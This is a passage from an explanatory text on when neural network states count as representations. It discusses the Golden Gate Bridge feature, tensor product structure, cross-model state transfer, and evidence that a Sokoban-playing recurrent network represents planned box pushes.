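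Requiring use across tasks would exclude some good candidates. If a network only names capitals, its version of A would fail simply because the network has one task. Yetman avoids this problem by presenting the four conditions as jointly sufficient and staying neutral about whether they are necessary, so a state that fails them may still have content.

Rhee goes further and doubts that content is a link between one state and one thing. People judge whether a speaker is referring to Paris by a profile of abilities, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and continuing the conversation sensibly. Rhee argues that if language models refer to anything, they do it through similar profiles, which are spread over many numbers. On this view, we shouldn't expect a single state to pass every test for Spain.

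### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in a language model shows how easy it is to confuse these conditions. In 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) go through the evidence about it step by step in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

The feature was active for many kinds of reference to the bridge, including indirect descriptions, text in various languages, and images. This shows it is sensitive to the bridge, but a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would respond to all these inputs too. The researchers therefore tested its *activation specificity*, meaning whether it becomes strongly active only when the concept is present. It was most strongly active only for the Golden Gate Bridge, although similar bridges and other San Francisco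 sights could activate it weakly.

Activation specificity differs from causal specificity, which concerns a state's effects. A feature could respond only to the bridge and have no effect on the output, or respond to all sorts of inputs and still have finely graded effects.

The researchers tested the feature's effects by *steering*, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs. When they fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought every conversation back to the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its beautiful orange colour.

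This is good evidence that the feature can influence the model's output about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because its activation never gets that high without intervention. A feature that usually contributes little could still dominate the output at ten times its maximum.

Neither activation specificity nor steering shows when an activation is correct. Claude was wrong to say that it was a bridge, but the experimenters had forced the value on it, so the mistake wasn't its own. The weak activations for other landmarks might be errors, or the feature might stand for something slightly broader than the bridge, which is the disjunction problem again. Beckmann and Queloz mention two possible standards. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge an application as correct or incorrect, while others require that the state have the function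 of representing the bridge, a function that training might supply.

A researcher could build on Harding's test by looking for an example where a prompt about another red suspension bridge strongly activates the feature without steering, and the model gives facts about San Francisco. If turning the feature down corrects the answer, and turning down other equally active features doesn't, there is a good case that the model applied the feature wrongly.

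### Combination

Even a feature that passes such a test might be only a detector. Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, discusses a program that learned to recognise spatial relations such as "above" and "into" in simple cartoons. One of its units output 1 when one object was above another. Touretzky denied that the program contained any symbols, because symbols combine systematically into larger structures. The program could not combine "above" with "cup" and "table" to distinguish a cup above a table from a table above a cup.

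If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called a *tensor product representation*, which pairs each word, or *filler*, with a *role*, such as subject or object. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table for each pair, and adding up the tables gives the representation of the whole sentence.

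Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

- cats as subject, dogs as object: first row (1, 0), second row (0, 1)
- dogs as subject, cats as object: first row (0, 1), second row (1, 0)

The tables differ, so a later part of the network can tell who is chasing whom.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks develop this structure without anyone building it in. They looked for representations of the form

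E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where E is the network's own vector for the input, each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers trained the vectors in this equation to imitate E as closely as possible. Then they replaced E with the output of the equation and let the rest of the network continue. Their measure, *approximation accuracy*, is the share of test inputs for which the network still produced the whole correct output.

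They began with networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters, and trained ten networks for each combination of task and design, using four designs. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the average approximation accuracy was above 0.99 for 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.973 for the other. When every letter had the same role, the equation did badly, as it should if the networks keep track of order. This simpler equation worked well for sorting letters alphabetically, where their original order doesn't matter.

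A flexible enough equation can imitate almost anything, so it matters that this one is quite rigid. For example, with positions counted from the left, the vectors for lists must satisfy

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

Extra roles didn't guarantee success either. An alternative scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles instead of 21 and did worse.

McCoy and colleagues also found this structure in seven large language models. In one experiment, they edited a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for new pairings, which is the sort of systematic combination that Touretzky required. After being fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it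 worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

The results have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. A person has to propose the roles. The equation may also contain distinctions that the network lacks, since an equation with positions counted from both ends can fit a network that encodes position only from the left. A good fit therefore shows that the network's vectors have some structure of this kind, but not that the network has every role in the equation.

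The combination condition excludes G, S and the wire in the street lamp, but it also excludes A. The country network can hold only one country at a time and cannot represent "Spain is larger than Italy". A network that could represent such comparisons would need to give Spain and Italy different roles. Still, it seems wrong to conclude that A has no content. As Anderson and Perlis argued about the robot Genghis, a state can represent something without being a symbol, so combination is better treated as a condition on symbols.

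Combination doesn't solve the disjunction problem either. If we replaced "Spain" with "Spain or Spa" throughout a description of a network's structures, every filler would still fit its role. Touretzky thought that cognitive scientists could leave it to philosophers to explain how symbols get their meaning, and should study how people build and use symbols, as when they extend the word "heart" to artichokes and arguments.

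### Moving a state into another model

If a state's content depends on its consumers, the same information might produce different results in a different network. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, moved states from one language model to another, using a small network trained to convert the source model's middle-layer states into the corresponding states of the target model. The test compared each converted state with the target's own states for 20 questions. For three pairs of models, the closest match was the state for the same question 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

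The harder test measured whether a converted state would affect what the target wrote. The target was given only the prompt "Answer:", and the experiment replaced the state at its end with the converted state for a question such as "What is the square of 9?" The target then wrote up to 25 tokens (words or parts of words). A trial succeeded if the target's representation of that text was closer to the right question than to the other 19. For comparison, the experiment also inserted the state for a different question.

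In transfers from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, seven of 30 trials (23.3%) succeeded, compared with none in the control condition (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). The other two pairs, both with Mistral-7B as the target, showed no effect, even though conversion had worked equally well for them. This is modest evidence of a transfer, since the successes were few and came from only one pair of models.

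In successful trials, Phi-3-mini usually didn't answer the question. It wrote about the area of a triangle after receiving the state for the square of 9, and about how many legs animals have after receiving the state for the number of wheels on a bicycle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a *vehicle*, the pattern that carries content, and not its meaning.

That may be too strong. Wheels and legs are both things people count, and squares and areas both belong to school mathematics, so some coarse content may have survived while the details were lost. The conversion also changed the pattern itself, so the two models never had exactly the same vehicle. The experiment does show that a state can move a model's output measurably towards the right question without giving the model the content of that question, which a researcher could not tell from the 23.3% alone.

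### States that fit no human concept

All the examples so far depend on the assumption that people have a word for the right content. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that this may be false of some states. They distinguish identifying a state from interpreting it. Researchers identify a state when they can find it reliably, measure when it is active and change it with stable effects. They interpret it when they can use human concepts to express what it distinguishes. Pierucci and colleagues also call identification "designation", but they mean that the researcher picks out the state, whereas in Newell's sense the state picks out something else.

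Their argument relies partly on the number of possible properties. A property of a network's states amounts to a set of those states, and N states have 2ᴺ such sets. Ten on-or-off neurons have 1,024 possible states, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. No language has short descriptions for more than a tiny fraction of them. If we treat the number of states as infinite, most properties have no finite description.

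This shows only that such states could exist. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, and a trained network may use none of the indescribable ones. Their second argument is more persuasive. Most methods could hardly find such a state, because researchers begin with a human concept and look for it. A probe, for example, needs labels that someone has chosen. Repeatedly finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that networks contain little else.

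They suggest looking for three signs together. The state should be identifiable across many contexts, changing it should have reproducible effects, and attempts to describe it should give weak or unstable results even though the state itself is stable. Unstable descriptions alone would prove little, since an arbitrary direction in a vector would also be hard to describe. The other two signs help rule out an arbitrary direction, particularly if several independent methods find the same state.

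Some states may stand for things we have no word for. Researchers could still investigate such a state's function, use and combination by studying its training history, the parts of the network that use it and the structures it enters. But they couldn't run Harding's test for error, because it requires a true label for each input. An engineer could therefore control the state and know a good deal about its function without being able to say when it was wrong.

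### Why the tests need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a different objection, that researchers can't tell which mental state a network is in from its internals unless they also study its behaviour in a wide range of contexts.

Rival concepts often apply to the same examples. For instance, researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and concluded that models represent truth. But in a typical dataset, the true statements are also the ones that sound reasonable and that experts widely believe, so the probe could be detecting any of these properties. One such probe, trained only on affirmative statements, didn't generalize to statements containing "not". The choice of concept also mattered in the Othello model, where results differed greatly depending on whether researchers labelled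 the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

Friedman and Duede's other main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both attitudes guide what the lawyer says, and both have to be fairly consistent. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A probe that has learned only to separate true statements from false ones can't distinguish the two attitudes. In addition to a successful probe, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires coherence among a model's beliefs and uniformity across subjects, but Friedman and Duede reply that many states of acceptance would meet those conditions too.

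According to Friedman and Duede, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever draw a more radical conclusion, that findings about a model's internal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Friedman and Duede don't go that far, and expect such findings to be useful once behaviour has shown researchers what to look for. They borrow an example from neuroscience, in which someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never guess that feathers have anything to do with flight.

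Their criticism is fair when applied to anyone who relies on a probe alone. It has less force against the tests in this section, because all except the study of a state's history already involve behaviour. Harding checks whether the output improves, and Yetman requires robust behaviour related to the feature, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. But behaviour alone isn't enough either. A long list of prompts and answers could reproduce everything the country network does, including its mistake about Spa, without containing any state that corresponds to A.

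A more informative test would vary the context while measuring the state. Suppose a model has a state that seems to be its belief that a bridge is safe. Researchers could keep the evidence fixed and change only the consequences of being wrong, from a missed appointment to a fatal accident. If the state changes along with the model's answer, it behaves more like acceptance than belief. If the answer becomes more cautious while the state stays the same, the caution must come from elsewhere in the network, and the state is a better candidate for a belief.

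## A complete test on one case: plans in a Sokoban-playing network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban represents its planned moves. Two other papers examine networks of the same design, so we have enough evidence to apply the tests in order and decide whether the claim holds.

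### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. The study's version has an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four target squares, and the player wins by getting every box onto a target. A good player has to look ahead because the worker can't pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible.

The network learned by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing a level, and a small penalty for every step. It is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no model of the game in which to try out moves. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

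The design is called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The network updates its layers three times before every move, and each round of updates is called a *tick*. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a plan could develop over many ticks.

Networks of this design behave as if they plan. For instance, they solve more levels if researchers make the worker stand still for the first few steps. A large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for two facts about each square:

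- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the worker will next push a box off the square.
- *Worker approach direction* is the direction of the worker's next step onto the square.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

### The claim with its slots filled

With Newell's state X, source Y and process P filled in, the claim about boxes becomes:

- X is the 32 numbers for one square in one layer's memory, after the last tick before a move.
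- Y is the direction in which the worker will next push a box off that square, or "never".
- P is the later ticks and the output stage, which together choose the worker's moves.

This Y is unusual because it lies in the future. In the country network, A takes its value from a prompt that names a country, but here the push comes after the state and may result from it. Baker and colleagues point out that treating representations as information works best for things in the immediate environment, because it is unclear what sensory data a state about the future would depend on. A practical problem is that anything that helps to cause a push will also predict it, including a signal that merely moves the worker one square.

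### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a square's direction from its 32 numbers. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the board itself, where each square shows only what is currently on it.

For more than nine in ten squares, the value of box push direction is "never", so a probe that always guessed "never" would be more than 90% accurate. The researchers therefore used F1 scores. The F1 score for a value is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that value and rarely predicts it for other squares. A perfect probe would score 1. The study reports a separate score for each of the five values, and the table gives their average.

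| What the probe receives | Box push direction | Worker approach direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| One square of layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| One square of layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| One square of the board | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3-by-3 patch of layer 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 3-by-3 patch of the board | 0.52 | 0.46 |

A one-square probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Probes of the network's memory barely improve when they also read the neighbouring squares, which suggests that the network stores each direction at the square it concerns.

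The baseline is weak, however. A small patch of the board usually doesn't show where the targets are, while the memory for a single square can contain information from the whole board. The comparison shows that the network combines information from across the board, but a network with random weights might do some of that too. Bush and colleagues did not report this control, but they did probe versions of the network saved during training. The scores rose mostly in the early stages, so much of this ability probably comes from training.

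The network seems to organise its plans by place rather than as a timed list of moves, such as "left, left, up", at least in any format that a linear probe can read. Probes that received a layer's entire memory predicted the move a given number of steps ahead only a little better than the baseline did.

### How the plans form

Drawn on the board, the probes' predictions form chains of arrows that link boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the worker stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks in each game. The F1 scores rose over those ticks, so the arrows matched the worker's later moves more closely.

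In levels the researchers designed by hand, chains grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one level, the first chain took a box down a corridor by the shortest route, but the box would then have blocked the worker's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the chain switched to a longer route. In another level, two chains led to the same target until one switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

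These are selected examples, but one experiment was more systematic. It used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The network solved at least half the levels without extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if a chain has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

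It is less clear whether the network compares whole plans and chooses the best. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) looked for a state that records each plan's value and found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later identified much of the mechanism. Some weights extend a chain one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a chain and erase it, and where two directions compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. A network could represent a route in this way without giving it an overall score.

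### Writing a different plan into the memory

To test whether the network uses these states, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

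There were 200 levels for the worker's route and 200 for a box's route. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of similar length. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over five probes.

| Layer | Worker's route, probe vectors | Worker's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
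| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors worked much better, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often. This may be because each level has only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one favours the other. The random vectors' results also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the worker's route. Without the "never" vectors, success fell much further for the worker's route than for the box's. The 98.8% therefore partly measures how well the "never" vectors block a route.

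Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test on their own network of the same design, using difficult levels from a standard collection. Changing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, but changing the worker's direction did so in only 7.1%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results with the worker: its planned path affects its next move only when it isn't pushing a box, and the probes gave weight to parts of the memory that merely correlate with the plan. They found the relevant parts by inspection. These parts are called *channels*, and each is one of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares. When they edited these channels directly and counted a success if any alternative direction worked, the worker's score rose from 20.7% to 53.2% and the boxes' from 82.5% to 86.3%.

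They also erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the network uses what it stores in the path channels.

### Does each direction produce its own push?

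The study tests causal specificity only in part. Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected their levels, so they wrote all four directions across the whole set. But each level had only one alternative route, so we don't know what writing another direction at the same square would have done.

The 49.3% from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues comes closer to an answer, because they tried to redirect boxes in ordinary play. Their more generous score, which counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level, was 82.5%. The network tended not to follow a written direction if it would have left a box stuck. That lowers the measured specificity, but it is reasonable behaviour for a network that checks a planned push against the rest of the board.

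The missing experiment would put a box in an open space where the worker can reach every side and no push ruins the level. Researchers would write each of the four directions at the box's square in turn and record which push follows. If the written direction always determined the push, the state would score 2 bits. A table of written directions against actual pushes would also show whether the pushes in failed cases are random or tend to follow the network's original plan.

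### Can the plan be wrong?

Bush and colleagues give good evidence that it can. They built 200 levels in which the nearest push blocks a corridor the worker needs to enter. Without extra time, the network solved none of them. When the researchers wrote in the direction that moves the box out of the way, the network solved levels it otherwise failed.

This is close to Harding's test for error, but it lacks her check that other information in the state stays the same. Researchers could add that check by running probes for other properties before and after the edit. The standard of correctness is also firmer than in the Spa and Spain example, because blocking the corridor makes the level impossible however anyone labels the state, and training rewarded the network for finishing levels.

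The test for error depends on choosing the right source, though, and the original Y may be the wrong one. Bush and colleagues gave the network levels with no worker on the board. Nobody can push a box in such a level, so the correct value for every square is "never". The probes still found routes from boxes to targets. Either all those routes were errors, or the states stand for steps in a possible route rather than pushes that will happen.

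The second reading is better because it explains why the plans form without a worker, and why they usually change when researchers add a wall across a route. In ordinary levels, the planned push and the actual push nearly always coincide, as country and capital do in the country network, but in levels without a worker the network plans pushes that never happen. The evidence is a few examples, and in some of these levels the plan later disappeared for reasons the researchers could not explain. A larger test could compare how well the probes predict workable routes in levels with and without a worker.

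### What uses the plan?

The experiments of Bush and colleagues show an effect on the worker's moves but don't distinguish the parts of the network that produce it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced several of these parts. In later ticks, the network uses existing arrows to extend a chain. The channels for the worker's path copy the boxes' routes, shifted by one square because the worker has to stand behind a box to push it. Other channels extract the next move from the worker's path. In each case, reading the state as a step in a route explains what the consumer does with it.

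However, all of these consumers help choose moves. The network also has a separate output that estimates the remaining reward. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but they don't test it. An experimenter could write in a route six steps longer and check whether the estimate falls. Bush and colleagues trained their network to value a reward 3% less for each step of delay, so the rewards at the end of the longer route should count for about 17% less. A matching fall would be good evidence that a second kind of consumer uses the state as a route.

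### Could it be a motor command?

A motor command here means a state that only makes the worker take its next step. Such a state would predict the next move, and editing the state would change that move, so it could pass both probing and patching. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the findings of Bush and colleagues into separate claims, one of which is that the states predict several future steps, not only the next action.

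The study rules out the possibility that the network's state is only a motor command. Its probes recover directions for squares that the worker won't reach until much later, and the arrows change while the worker stands still. In the other network, the probe for boxes predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

The box interventions are a further argument that the network's state represents a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies language models, counts a state as a plan only if it affects the planned word and the model prepares a context in which that word fits. Sokoban involves similar preparation. To push a box to the right, the worker must first get to its left side. This may mean walking left, which a command to move right would not produce.

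Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the motor commands elsewhere in the memory. Eight channels hold only the next move, and four of these spread it across the whole board for the output stage. The path channels store later moves, in some cases more than ten steps ahead. When one box must move right across a square and another must later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the downward push until the first box has gone, after which a short-term channel holds it.

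Editing the next-move channels changed the worker's action in about 99% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the boxes' path channels. A researcher who looked only for the state with the strongest effect would therefore have picked the next-move channels and missed the plan in the path channels.

Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step, or until the worker reached the relevant square, so their results don't show that the network can store a plan written into it and act on it later. That still needs to be tested. Researchers could change the planned push at a distant square, stop intervening, and see whether the worker follows the changed plan when it gets there. They would need a level with two equally good routes, because Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the network usually replaces a worse plan once the intervention stops.

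### The country network under every test

The same tests give the following results for the invented network. Swaps are interchange interventions between prompts that name different countries, and each state is paired with the variable *country*. Bits are given first for questions about capitals, then for questions about languages.

| State | Probe: which country? | Dependence test | Successful swaps | Causal specificity | Can it be wrong about the country? | Can it combine into larger structures? | Best description |
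|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | passes | 100% | 2, 2 | yes | no | represents the country |
| D | 100% | fails | 0% | 0, 0 | not with any effect on the output | no | carries information about the country |
| G | 25% | passes | 0% | 1, 1 | only about whether the prompt names one | no | represents whether the prompt names a country |
| S | 50% | passes | 0% | 0, 0 | no | no | is used for setting the answer's probability |
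| K | 100% | passes | 50% | 2, 0 | only about its capital | no | represents the capital |

K's description also relies on the result that all its swaps succeed when we pair it with the variable *capital*. The combination column doesn't count against A, G or K, because combination is a condition on symbols.

### How to report a claim

A report can use one of three wordings, depending on the evidence.

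| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "carries information about" | On held-out inputs, a probe beats a constant guess and a classifier that sees only the input. If the claim is that the network learned the information, the probe also beats the same analysis on random networks. |
| "is used for" | Changing the state changes the named behaviour in the predicted direction, and does so more than control edits of the same size. |
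| "represents" | The state meets the first two standards. Its different values have different, matching effects, and inputs that separate the source from its rivals favour the source. The state can be wrong, and correcting it helps. The same content explains what each tested consumer does with it. |

Evidence for the first wording often comes without evidence for the second. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked language models to complete rhyming couplets and examined the state at the end of the first line. They distinguish "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can find, from "causally active planning sites", which affect the output when patched. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from this state. Patching in the state from a couplet with another rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B,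 but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The state therefore carries information about the rhyme in all three models, but there is evidence only in Gemma that the model uses it to choose the rhyme.

The wording should come with the state, the source, the process, the inputs and whatever remains untested. For the Sokoban network, a report could read:

- **Boxes:** In a DRC network playing Sokoban, the memory for a square represents the direction of a planned push from that square, for the parts of the network that extend routes and choose moves. Nobody has yet written all four directions at one square and compared the resulting pushes, or tested the output that estimates future reward.
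- **Worker:** The memory for a square carries information about the worker's next step onto it, and is used for choosing the worker's path in levels with two routes. The effect of editing it in difficult levels was weak, so "represents" would be premature.
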